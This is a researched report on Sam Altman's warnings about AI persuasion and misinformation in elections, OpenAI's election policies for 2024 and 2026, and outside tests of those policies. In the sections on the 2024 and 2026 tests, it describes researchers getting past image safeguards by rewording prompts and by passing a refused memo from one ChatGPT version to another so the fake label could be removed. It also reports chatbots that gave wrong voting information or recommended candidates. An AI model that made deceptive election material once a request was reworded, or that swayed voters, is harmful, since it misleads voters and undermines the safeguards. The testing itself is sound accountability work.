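# Sam Altman on AI-driven misinformation and the 2024 elections

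## What has Altman said about AI and elections?

Sam Altman is the co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Beginning in March 2023, he warned many times that people could use AI to deceive or manipulate the public, and he mentioned the 2024 elections in several of those warnings.

The technology was new to most of Altman's listeners. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. It answers typed requests by predicting one word after another, and it reached 100 million monthly users within a few months, according to Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023). GPT-4, a stronger model released in March 2023, scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a test for American lawyers. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, released in 2022, turned written descriptions into realistic pictures. Systems that produce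 text, images, sound or video on request are called generative AI. Their output was already appearing in politics. In May 2023 a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, went viral and caused a brief dip in the stock market, and the Republican National Committee had used AI-generated images in a campaign advertisement, as Futurism reported that summer.

More than 50 countries held national votes in 2024, and nearly half the world's population could take part. Many of those countries had last held a national vote before ChatGPT existed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, so 2024 was the first large round of elections with such tools in wide use.

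Misinformation is false or misleading content of any origin, and disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows something that did not happen. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt by people who hide their identities to sway politics. Altman kept returning to one-to-one persuasion, in which an AI tries to change one person's mind through a conversation or a message meant for that person. This often involves personalization, which means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient, but a conversation can persuade without it.

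### The first warning and the Senate hearing

Altman gave an early version of the warning to ABC News on 15 March 2023, in the week of GPT-4's release. When the interviewer, Rebecca Jarvis, asked about the worst possible outcome, Altman said there was a set of very bad ones. He first said that people could use the models for "large-scale disinformation", then named cyberattacks, according to the transcript hosted by BYU. He also expected other developers to release similar models without OpenAI's safety limits. At this stage, he feared that people who meant harm could produce more false material, faster. He treated "hallucinations", the false statements that a model generates as if they were fact, as a separate problem.

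Two months later, on 16 May 2023, he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, and elections became a central topic. *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), a transcript Justin Hendrix published, opens with the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, playing what sounded like his own opening remarks. Software had cloned his voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words.

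Josh Hawley, the panel's senior Republican, cited a research paper on predicting public opinion. Researchers at MIT and Google had adapted a language model to the news and other media that different groups take in, and found that it could then predict how those groups would answer opinion surveys. Hawley worried that a company, a campaign or a foreign government able to forecast public opinion this way could adjust its strategy until it got the behavior it wanted from voters. He compared this with the influence that Google's search rankings may have on undecided voters in the last days of a campaign, and said he thought the new models were far more powerful. He asked Altman whether people should worry about this for elections.

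Altman called it "one of my areas of greatest concern." He treated Hawley's scenario as one case of the models' more general ability to manipulate, persuade and supply "interactive disinformation" to one person at a time. With an election due the next year and the models improving, he thought this a significant worry. His emphasis had changed considerably since the ABC interview. A propagandist with a printing press can produce disinformation on a large scale, but before chatbots, answering each reader's objections took a human being for every conversation.

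Altman offered three remedies: companies "doing the right thing", regulation and public education. His specific proposals were mostly about disclosure. He said people should know when they are talking to an AI and when content they see might be generated, and the law should set out what a company must disclose when its models have such abilities. When Mazie Hirono later brought up a viral fake picture of Donald Trump under arrest, Altman again proposed labeling. He said the image would still be out there, but people would have to say that it was generated.

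Altman cited Photoshop as a precedent for public education. He said that when it appeared, people were fooled for a while and then quickly learned that a picture might be doctored. AI would be "like that, but on steroids". The comparison works reasonably well for deepfakes but less well for one-to-one persuasion. People learned about Photoshop because doctored pictures circulated in public, where others could examine and expose them, but outsiders cannot examine a private conversation. A persuasive argument also need not contain anything false. Altman partly acknowledged the difference, adding that interactivity and the ability to model people made the new case harder.

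Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, was sitting next to Altman and thought the danger was worse than Hawley had described. Hawley had imagined someone using a model to manipulate voters, but Marcus said the systems might manipulate people directly, "maybe not even intentionally". He cited a *Wall Street Journal* article about a chatbot altering its user's political beliefs, and a then-unpublished paper which found that writing with an opinionated language model changes the user's own views. He attributed the slant to the training data. A model trained on one newspaper will lean differently from one trained on another, its users may not notice, and outsiders could not check GPT-4 because OpenAI had not disclosed its training data. Telling people they are talking to an AI or banning malicious use would do little about this.

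Hawley then asked about a model trained on the personal data that social media companies collect, which could predict exactly what would hold each person's attention. Altman agreed that this was a reason for concern but said that OpenAI was not in that business and "we wouldn't have an ad-based business model". He said the company was not building profiles of its users and was so short of computer chips that it would rather they used the product less. Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) also says that OpenAI did not use customer data to build profiles for advertising. But when Cory Booker asked later that morning whether OpenAI would ever run ads, Altman said "I wouldn't say never", though he preferred subscriptions. By October 2025 he expected to try advertising at some point, as he told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust,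 Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He added that taking payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be catastrophic for users' trust in ChatGPT. Advertising is relevant to persuasion because a company that depends on targeted ads has a commercial reason to learn what influences each user, and in 2023 Altman had cited the lack of that reason as a point in OpenAI's favor.

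Altman wanted the government to license the most capable AI models, and at the time he considered persuasion serious enough to trigger that requirement. When Jon Ossoff pressed him to say which capabilities should require a license, Altman named two off the cuff: the ability to persuade, manipulate or influence a person's behavior or beliefs, and the ability to help create new biological agents.

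### The fake polling place

Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for election law, had her staff test ChatGPT by asking for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in a Lutheran church in Bloomington, Minnesota, including where voters should go instead. The tweet directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, an address ChatGPT had made up. Klobuchar asked Altman what he planned to do about this kind of false information.

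Altman began by rejecting the comparison with social media. He called ChatGPT a "single player experience". One user produces a text, can check or change it, and then has to post it somewhere else before it can reach anybody. OpenAI could act when the text is produced. The model refuses some requests, the company has usage policies (its rules on what customers may do with its products), and it monitors use, so that "at scale we can detect someone generating a lot of those tweets", even if a single tweet is harmless. In his written testimony, he also argued that false information "also requires distribution to cause significant harm".

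This is a sensible answer to mass-produced misinformation, because bulk generation leaves a pattern in OpenAI's records and social platforms have a second chance to catch the result. But in Klobuchar's example, her staff asked an ordinary question and got a false address, with no one intending to deceive. A voter who asked the same thing at home would have been misled by a single reply, which monitoring for bulk output would not have caught. The argument about distribution also doesn't apply to one-to-one persuasion, because the chatbot's message reaches the user as soon as the model writes it.

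### From the hearing to the election year

Altman raised the narrower fear again on a tour abroad. Speaking at University College London (Kahn, 2023) on 24 May 2023, he singled out the "interactive, personalized, persuasive ability" of AI systems as his worry about misinformation, according to a Verge report reproduced by TechYes.

In August, Altman wrote on X that he was nervous about AI's effect on future elections, "at least until everyone gets used to it", and that personalized one-to-one persuasion "combined with high-quality generated media" would be a powerful force. His expectation that people would get used to it repeats the Photoshop argument. The only remedy he offered was awareness, which he called better than nothing, and he promised some events to discuss the subject. Such worries were common that summer. Quartz mentioned his post alongside a June warning by Eric Schmidt, the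 former chief executive of Google, that AI misinformation would make the 2024 elections "a mess".

In his most quoted post on persuasion, on 25 October 2023, Altman predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes", as quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. The post did not mention elections. It predicted the order in which abilities would arrive but gave no date, so nothing that happened in 2024 could have refuted it.

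At a TIME event in December 2023, Altman said that election interference as people knew it meant troll farms, offices full of people paid to post under false names, which "make one great meme, and that spreads out". He was more concerned about an AI that has read everything a person ever wrote online and then, at exactly the right moment, "sends one message customized for you that really changes the way you think". This mechanism relies on timing and knowledge of the target, rather than on the back-and-forth conversation he had described to the Senate. He never chose between the two mechanisms. They call for different evidence, since a chatbot might be persuasive in discussion but gain little from having information about the person it is talking to.

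Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed AI and elections at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January 2024. Nadella played the risk down somewhat, saying that disinformation was nothing new in elections. Altman was less sure. "I don't think this will be the same as before," he said, adding that it was a mistake "to try to fight the last war". OpenAI had announced election rules for its products the day before, but Altman said, "Our mind is not at ease."

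Altman also said at Davos that America was "going to be fine no matter what happens in this election". In Bloomberg's account, he was discussing how politics would affect AI, and he went on to say that AI too would be fine whatever happened after the election. He meant that the country and the industry would get through either result. Quartz wrongly took the remark as proof that he was not particularly worried about AI's effect on voters. On that subject, he said the same day that OpenAI would have to watch "incredibly closely".

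On 7 May 2024, Altman spoke with two scholars from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, in a webinar transcribed as *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024). When Valerie Wirtschafter observed that much of the feared flood of AI content had not appeared, Altman agreed that "we have not seen the predicted flood of misinformation yet", but said it might still come. He credited better detection by the platforms and what he called societal antibodies, meaning the public's acquired suspicion. More misinformation of the existing kind did not worry him much. He thought attention and monitoring should go to sophisticated one-on-one persuasion that only AI could carry out.

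Her colleague Michael O'Hanlon suggested that if the new threat worked person by person, it might do less damage than the Russian trolls and leaked emails of 2016. Altman disagreed. He said personalized persuasion was "actually scarier to me" because it was "harder to detect" and "probably more powerful", and because an AI can talk to a great many people at once. Scale makes this fear coherent, because canvassers have always persuaded voters individually, but a campaign can afford only so many of them.

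If one-to-one persuasion leaves few public traces, however, Altman's warning is hard to test by watching elections, because a lack of visible evidence would not show that no such persuasion happened. He said OpenAI was looking for signals of it in the use of its own tools. Those records could show some cases, but not what people did with other companies' models.

When asked at Brookings about safeguards for video and voice tools, Altman also suggested that more people should think about authenticating what is real. He said a politician could cryptographically sign an important message so that anyone could check where it came from. He also said that his main worry was the speed and size of AI's effect on the economy, not elections, and that he feared people had stopped taking that effect seriously.

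### The charge of self-interest

From the beginning, critics noticed that Altman was warning about products he sold. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers...*, remarked mildly that Altman was "notably forthcoming" about the dangers for the head of an AI company. Futurism sometimes found it hard to take him seriously because he profits from the tools. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The One AI Skill That Worries Sam Altman More Than Intelligence* went further and argued that models like GPT-4 would help bring about the personalized disinformation he warned about.

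The Verge report from London quoted a different complaint from Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She said people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future" and draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, including the spread of misinformation. Some also suspected regulatory capture, in which rules written with an industry's help end up protecting its leaders. At the Senate hearing, Marcus described the danger as requirements so burdensome that only big companies can meet them.

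Altman answered some of this criticism when he told the senators that he held no equity in OpenAI, and that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, not on start-ups or open-source developers. Marcus, who was sitting beside Altman and had no reason to flatter him, said for the record that Altman's fears were plainly sincere. Futurism, though irritated, granted that Altman was right to worry and that a fearful developer was probably better than a careless one.

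None of these replies fully answers the charge. A chief executive without shares still wants his company to succeed, and warning that a product may be superhumanly persuasive also implies that the product is good. But Altman's motives don't determine whether his forecast was right. West's objection is weaker against the election warning than against talk of distant superintelligence, because Altman named a date eighteen months away and a harm that others could look for. The critics could fairly ask whether he acted on the warning. Regulation was one of the three remedies he had proposed, but at a Senate hearing in May 2025 he and other executives urged a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, called this a notable shift in posture.

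### Since the 2024 vote

Altman has continued to talk about bots and persuasion since November 2024, but seldom in connection with elections. On 3 September 2025 he wrote on X that he had never taken the "dead internet theory" very seriously, but that there now seemed to be "a lot of LLM-run twitter accounts", meaning accounts run by large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The theory holds that bots, not people, now produce much of what appears online. The Daily Dot's *Sam Altman, OpenAI CEO, is starting to buy into dead internet theory* (2025) reported that many commenters told him he was responsible. A few days later he said that people had begun to talk like AI, which made some interactions "feel very fake", as Lake (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI*. These are a heavy user's impressions of the site and are not based on a count of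 accounts. They fit poorly with the confidence he had expressed at Brookings about defenses against mass-produced content.

In his conversation with Cowen on 17 October 2025, Altman said that people who think about AI safety mostly fear either a bad person using AI or an AI that deliberately seizes power. He found a third, less discussed possibility scarier, that models might "accidentally take over the world". If everyone is talking to the same model, and it keeps learning from those conversations, it may subtly convince people of something with "no intention" on anyone's part. This is very close to what Marcus had told the Senate in 2023, when Altman was still speaking mainly of disinformation, which requires someone who intends to deceive. Altman's fear also applies to OpenAI's own product in normal use, so a policy against misuse by customers would not address it.

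Cowen was unconvinced, saying that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade. Altman replied, "I hope you're right." *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that offer evidence against Cowen's view.

In September 2026 Altman warned again, this time about the power of the next models in general. He told Axios for *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that they would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He had forecast to the Senate that AI able to persuade people one by one was a significant danger to the 2024 election. No public statement has been found in which he says whether that forecast was right.

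## What rules did OpenAI set, and did they hold?

OpenAI (2024) published its election rules on 15 January. Some restricted what customers could build, and OpenAI could enforce these by closing accounts. Others changed how ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E responded to anyone's requests. Most of the rules dealt with deception, and only the ban on campaigning dealt with persuasion itself.

### The rules of January 2024

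OpenAI barred customers from building applications for political campaigning or lobbying. It said it was still trying to understand how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion", and would keep the ban until it knew more. For example, a campaign could not use OpenAI's models in a program that wrote a different appeal to each voter on a list, even if every appeal was true.

OpenAI also banned chatbots that pretend to be real people or institutions, such as a candidate or a local government, because people want to know whom they are dealing with. Within days it suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination, The Washington Post reported that month. The bot broke both rules and was easy to catch because it was public and had the candidate's name on it. A program that sent private messages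 to voters would be much harder to notice.

OpenAI also banned applications that keep people from voting by misstating who can vote or when and where to do it, or by telling people that a vote is meaningless.

OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, declined requests to depict real people, including candidates. OpenAI also attached provenance data to DALL·E 3 images using a standard called C2PA. Under this standard, the generator writes a record of the image's origin into the file and signs it cryptographically, so that software can detect a forged or altered record. A screenshot of the image lacks the record because it is a new file.

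OpenAI was therefore also testing a detector that estimated from the image itself whether DALL·E had made it. In the company's own early tests, the detector still worked on images that had been edited in common ways. Researchers got access in May 2024, but the tool was only for DALL·E images, so it was little help with fakes from other generators.

The last measure addressed the kind of error Klobuchar's staff had found, a made-up polling place on Elm Street. When Americans asked ChatGPT procedural questions such as where to vote, it would send them to CanIVote.org, through an arrangement with the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members include most states' chief election officials. OpenAI added a similar referral for the European Parliament election that spring.

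These rules were company policy, which OpenAI could change whenever it liked. Axios' *OpenAI unveils plans for tackling abuse ahead of 2024 elections* noted that a week earlier the company had quietly deleted an explicit ban on military uses.

### How Altman defended them

At Davos, the day after the announcement, Altman promised close monitoring and admitted he was uneasy. At Brookings in May, Wirtschafter suggested that AI might help campaigns with little money compete with richer ones, and asked how that fitted with OpenAI's restrictions. Altman agreed that there were benefits but called the restrictions "a judgment call". Given what the company knew, he found the case for limiting the harm easier to see than the case for allowing the benefits.

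That matches the published reason for the ban and seems a fair position for a company that didn't know how persuasive its product was. But honest campaigns would obey the rule and lose a cheap assistant, while a covert propagandist could ignore it or use another company's model.

Wirtschafter also relayed a question about why OpenAI would not hold back Sora, its video generator, until after the election. The company had shown Sora but not released it. Altman replied that OpenAI had never said it would release Sora before then, but that other companies might release such tools and the world should be prepared. He said OpenAI generally shows a technology first, then gives it to outside testers, then to a few thousand users and only later to everyone. In slides from the same month, OpenAI (2024) noted that Voice Engine, its voice-cloning tool, was open only to researchers and that its output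 carried a watermark. Sora reached the public in December 2024, a month after the US vote. Holding a tool back is probably the most reliable safeguard OpenAI had, because users can get around the limits on a tool only if they have access to it.

Altman's other idea was that politicians could cryptographically sign their real messages. A signature requires only the speaker's cooperation, whereas a C2PA label on an AI image requires the cooperation of whoever made the fake, or at least of the company whose tool they used. But signatures help only if voters learn to doubt messages without them, and most genuine footage of a politician comes from other people's cameras.

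### The Munich accord and the deepfake bill

In February 2024, OpenAI and other leading technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Three months later, Wirtschafter told Altman she had heard little about the accord since and asked what had become of its commitments. Altman, who did not have the document in front of him, said all the companies were "super focused" on the elections and OpenAI would be paranoid until they were over, but he did not name any commitment that a company had fulfilled. He described antitrust law as an obstacle because competitors who coordinate risk breaking it, so they need lawyers in the room and cannot simply call each other.

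The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, assessed the companies' pledges in February 2025 and found them vague, uneven and hard to evaluate. Altman's answer had already suggested this. Nobody can show that a company broke a pledge that lacks specific actions and deadlines.

OpenAI also endorsed a bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, on 14 May 2024. Its sponsors included Klobuchar and Hawley, the two senators who had pressed Altman hardest on elections a year earlier. The bill would ban distributing deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video about federal candidates in political advertising, with exceptions to protect free speech. It did not pass in that Congress. Its sponsors reintroduced it as S. 1213, and OpenAI endorsed it again in May 2026, when it was still a proposal.

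The endorsement required little of OpenAI, because the bill would restrict the people who distribute a deepfake and not the company whose tool made it. The bill would also not cover many fakes, such as a photograph of ballots in a dumpster, because they show no candidate. Outsiders were getting that kind of image from ChatGPT.

### The tests of 2024

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested four image generators in a study published in March. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts, half asking for Trump or Biden in compromising situations and half for scenes of election fraud or voter intimidation. They tried each prompt in plain words, then reworded it to get past the safeguards. They counted a test as a safeguard failure if either version produced an image that at least two of three reviewers found realistic and misleading.

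The four tools failed in 41 percent of runs. ChatGPT Plus, the paid version that included DALL·E, did best, at 28 percent, and Midjourney did worst, at 65 percent. ChatGPT blocked every image of a candidate but failed on 55 percent of the voting prompts. All its failures came after the researchers reworded plain requests, which had produced nothing realistic. In one case, instead of requesting a militia intimidating voters, they asked for men walking from a tournament of airsoft, a game played with replica guns, toward a line of people outside a school with a "vote today" sign.

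OpenAI's policies at the time also prohibited pictures of ballot boxes and protests that might influence politics, but the company seems to have had no reliable way to enforce this rule. Software can recognize a request for Joe Biden fairly easily, even when the user describes him without naming him. A request for a dumpster full of paper is harder to catch because the image is harmless in most contexts. Twenty voting prompts is a small sample, and few ordinary users would work this hard at rewording, though people who make disinformation would.

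Election officials and other experts first tested the answers that AI models give voters ten days after OpenAI's announcement. At a workshop described in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024), more than 40 of them put 26 questions to five models and rated the 130 answers. A majority of raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. GPT-4 did much better than the other models, but one in five of its answers was wrong. One wrong answer was that voters in Texas could wear a MAGA hat to the polls, which state law forbids. Another was that people with felony convictions in Nevada would need to have their rights restored, which happens automatically on release from prison.

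None of GPT-4's answers mentioned CanIVote.org, but OpenAI had promised that referral in ChatGPT, and the testers had used the API, the interface through which developers connect their own software to a model. The result is better evidence about apps that other companies build on GPT-4, whose users may not know which model is answering them. GPT-4 had improved on the question that had embarrassed OpenAI in the Senate. Asked where to vote in a given zip code, it declined to list polling places and gave correct links to official sources, while Google's Gemini produced long lists of wrong addresses.

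### What changed for 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced its rules for the next round of elections, and it updated them on 20 October, two weeks before the US midterms. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) replaces the ban on campaigning applications with a narrower restriction.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | No applications for campaigning or lobbying | No "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure; internal work allowed |
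| Advertising | ChatGPT carried no ads | No political ads |
| Images | DALL·E declines to depict real people | Scenes of election interference, or that may discourage voting, come out as cartoons |
| Provenance | C2PA metadata; a detector for selected testers | C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks; a public checking tool |
| Voting questions | Referral to CanIVote.org | Information from Democracy Works inside ChatGPT, with official links |
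| Results | Advice to check news agencies | Live Associated Press vote counts |

Campaign staff may now use ChatGPT for briefings, planning, translation, everyday writing and administration, which partly meets Wirtschafter's request. OpenAI introduced the first ban because in 2024 it did not yet know how persuasive its tools were. In 2026 it justified the remaining restriction by saying that the public, policymakers, campaigns and companies were still working out norms for AI in politics. It did not say in the announcement how persuasive the tools are, although the first ban was supposed to last until it knew.

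The rule against political ads was new because ChatGPT now carries ads. Altman had told Hawley in 2023 that OpenAI was not in the advertising business. The rule removes the most direct way for a campaign to buy access to users' conversations, but OpenAI committed to it only for the current election cycle.

SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed, fixes the main weakness of metadata because it is part of the picture itself, and OpenAI says it can survive screenshots. Democracy Works, a nonprofit, compiles voting rules with state and local officials and tracks changes, so ChatGPT can now show this information directly instead of sending people elsewhere. Axios reported in *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* that the company was also offering security software to makers of voting systems.

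### Before the midterms

The Brennan Center tested the image safeguards between February and August 2026 and again in October. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, described the first round to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team asked chatbots to help write prompts for fake evidence of familiar conspiracy theories, then gave those prompts to image, video and audio tools. Every tool produced at least some deceptive material, and it was often very convincing.

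The researchers got around ChatGPT's safeguards by using two versions of it in turn. They first asked the slower "thinking" version for a government memo about a cover-up of election fraud. It refused, but offered a joke version from a "Department of Hypothetical Security" with a mark labeling it as fake. The researchers accepted, then gave the result to the faster version and asked it to remove the mark and restore the name of the Department of Homeland Security. It did so at once.

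By October OpenAI had closed that gap. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the fast version now drew the memo as a cartoon, the slow version refused outright, and ChatGPT consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Other companies' tools had got worse. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found real safety improvements at only one company, evidently OpenAI, among the makers of six image generators.

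One company's safeguard can be undone with another company's tool. When the researchers asked a tool from the video company Runway to show someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Gemini then put the ballots back when asked.

Two other accounts of safeguard tests appeared that autumn, but they probably add no independent evidence. Norden co-wrote *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026), which describes how easily users could bypass the safeguards of six models. Toluse Olorunnipa wrote in The Atlantic about researchers who got chatbots to depict a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox and FBI agents investigating a voter-registration group, according to Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). Those scenes closely resemble the Brennan Center's.

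The cartoon rule does not cover everything that the 2024 rules did. In late October NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures with false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT had blocked every candidate image but failed on more than half of the voting scenes. The two tests used different prompts, so the percentages do not measure a trend, but the pattern seems to have reversed, with working protection for voting scenes and little for candidates. The 2026 announcement also omits the refusal to depict real people, which was prominent in the 2024 rules. The wider industry had moved the same way. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) observed that AI videos of public figures used to be off-limits and that platforms were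 making them normal.

Provenance data did not make up for this. A California law that took effect in August 2026 requires AI companies to put digital labels in the images their tools make. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots do not look for these labels. In the Brennan Center's tests, chatbots called fake images real, even ones they had made themselves. Norden noted that the law does not require companies to make their labels readable by other companies' tools. A voter checking a suspicious picture therefore has to guess which company's tool to try.

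ChatGPT's answers to voters held up better, at least compared with its rivals'. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026 with questions about ten states in English and Spanish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first. In English, 89 percent of its answers to ordinary voter questions were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent for all six models. In Spanish, the figures were 82 percent and 55 percent. The researchers asked each question once, deliberately chose states with changing or disputed rules, and used GPT-5.5 through a developer interface that may lack ChatGPT's election safeguards. They also ran the test before the Democracy Works information went live.

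In October, a test of seven chatbots by the consulting firm Dewey Square Group gave a similar figure. McQue (2026) reported on it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline or a required step. ChatGPT was wrong one time in ten, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and Anthropic's Claude one in three. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. NPR also tested five chatbots itself, and four of them gave lists of candidates to vote for when pressed.

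Broader questions produced more errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study that found a factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic errors at rates as high as 48 percent. Partnerships like the one with Democracy Works cover registration, deadlines and polling places, which officials publish in a standard form, but they help much less when a voter asks what a candidate stands for.

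For the vote itself, OpenAI opened an Election Operations Center that would run until officials had counted every ballot. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said the center brought the company's teams together to respond quickly to problems and enforce its policies, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026).

Outsiders can use an ordinary account to check images and voting answers, but not the ban on scaled campaign messaging, because only OpenAI can see how its customers use the models. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026), published two days after the midterms, reported that campaigns were increasingly using chatbots to talk with voters. It warned that the bots might give false information or make promises that the campaign did not endorse. OpenAI can forbid such chatbots on its own models, but campaigns can use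 models from other developers.

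## How much did AI affect the 2024 elections?

People used AI to make political content in most of the countries that voted in 2024, but researchers found no good evidence that it changed a national result. Most of what they could study was posted publicly, so the finding is much stronger for deepfakes and fake news sites than for the private persuasion that worried Altman.

### OpenAI's figures

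On 8 November 2024, three days after the US vote, OpenAI published figures on its safeguards. It estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz or Joe Biden in the month before Election Day. In the same month, ChatGPT directed people to CanIVote.org in about 1 million answers. On Election Day and the day after, it told people who asked about results to check news sources such as the Associated Press in about 2 million answers. OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence that influence operations had used its models to go viral or build a lasting audience with content about the US election.

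It is hard to say how much harm the 250,000 refusals prevented. OpenAI did not say how many people made the requests, how many of them wanted a joke picture, or how many went to another image generator. The count leaves out requests that got through, such as those for the ballot-fraud pictures that testers obtained that March.

The referrals are better evidence of a benefit, since a voter who gets an official link is less likely to end up at a made-up address. But OpenAI didn't say how many people followed the link or how many voting questions ChatGPT answered without one.

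### How OpenAI traced influence operations

OpenAI based its statement about influence operations on investigations it had been publishing since May. Its staff start with suspicious accounts, sometimes after a tip from another company, and use AI tools to help analyze the accounts' requests. They then look for the resulting text on websites and social media and check how many people reacted to it.

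OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published on 30 May 2024, describes five operations: two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial company in Israel. All five used OpenAI's models to write more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. Some also used the models to write replies to their own posts, to make the posts look popular. The operators still made mistakes, and some published ChatGPT's refusal messages.

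OpenAI rated each operation on the Breakout Scale, published by Brookings, which measures from 1 to 6 how far an operation's content spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. None of the five operations scored above Category Two, in which an operation is active on several platforms but real communities have not picked up its content.

By October OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, including hacking groups. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that four of them had produced at least some election content. An Iranian operation wrote about the US election, a Rwandan network about Rwanda's, the Israeli company briefly about India's, and an operation mainly concerned with Azerbaijan about the European Parliament's. OpenAI put all four in Category Two. The deception in the report that reached the most people on social media was a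 hoax about the use of AI that AI had not written.

In early August 2024, Microsoft published a report on websites that it linked to an Iranian operation known as Storm-2035. OpenAI used the report to find related ChatGPT accounts and announced on 16 August that it had banned them. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the operators used ChatGPT to generate articles for five websites, some posing as progressive news outlets and others as conservative ones. They also generated short comments in English and Spanish for a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account, in some cases by asking ChatGPT to reword what other users had written. The X accounts posed as supporters of both sides, and the operation posted under both #DumpTrump and #DumpKamala. It also posted about beauty and fashion, possibly to make the accounts look like those of ordinary users.

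OpenAI shared its findings, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network it had disrupted before. Most of the posts that OpenAI found had few or no likes, shares or comments, and it found no sign of anyone sharing the articles on social media. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Two. One operator nonetheless asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024). OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a second round of bans, after accounts probably linked to the same operation posted comments on X about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics.

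The evidence that Storm-2035 failed is fairly good, because three companies examined parts of the operation, and likes and shares are public. OpenAI's reports are weaker evidence about AI's effect on the elections as a whole. The company can investigate only people who use its own models, and only those it notices. It acknowledged in May that it does not always know how people distribute what its models produce. It was also judging the harm done with its own product.

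### What others counted

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, ran the longest series of independent studies considered here. Its researchers examined 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024 and found AI-enabled interference in 19, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*. That count came out before Britain voted in July, so it missed much of 2024. For the British, French and European Parliament elections that summer, the researchers found just 27 viral pieces of AI content, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*.

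In January 2025, Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute told a parliamentary committee that the institute had found "no conclusive evidence" of AI disinformation meaningfully affecting any election result in 2024. Stockwell gives two main reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*. There was little AI disinformation compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

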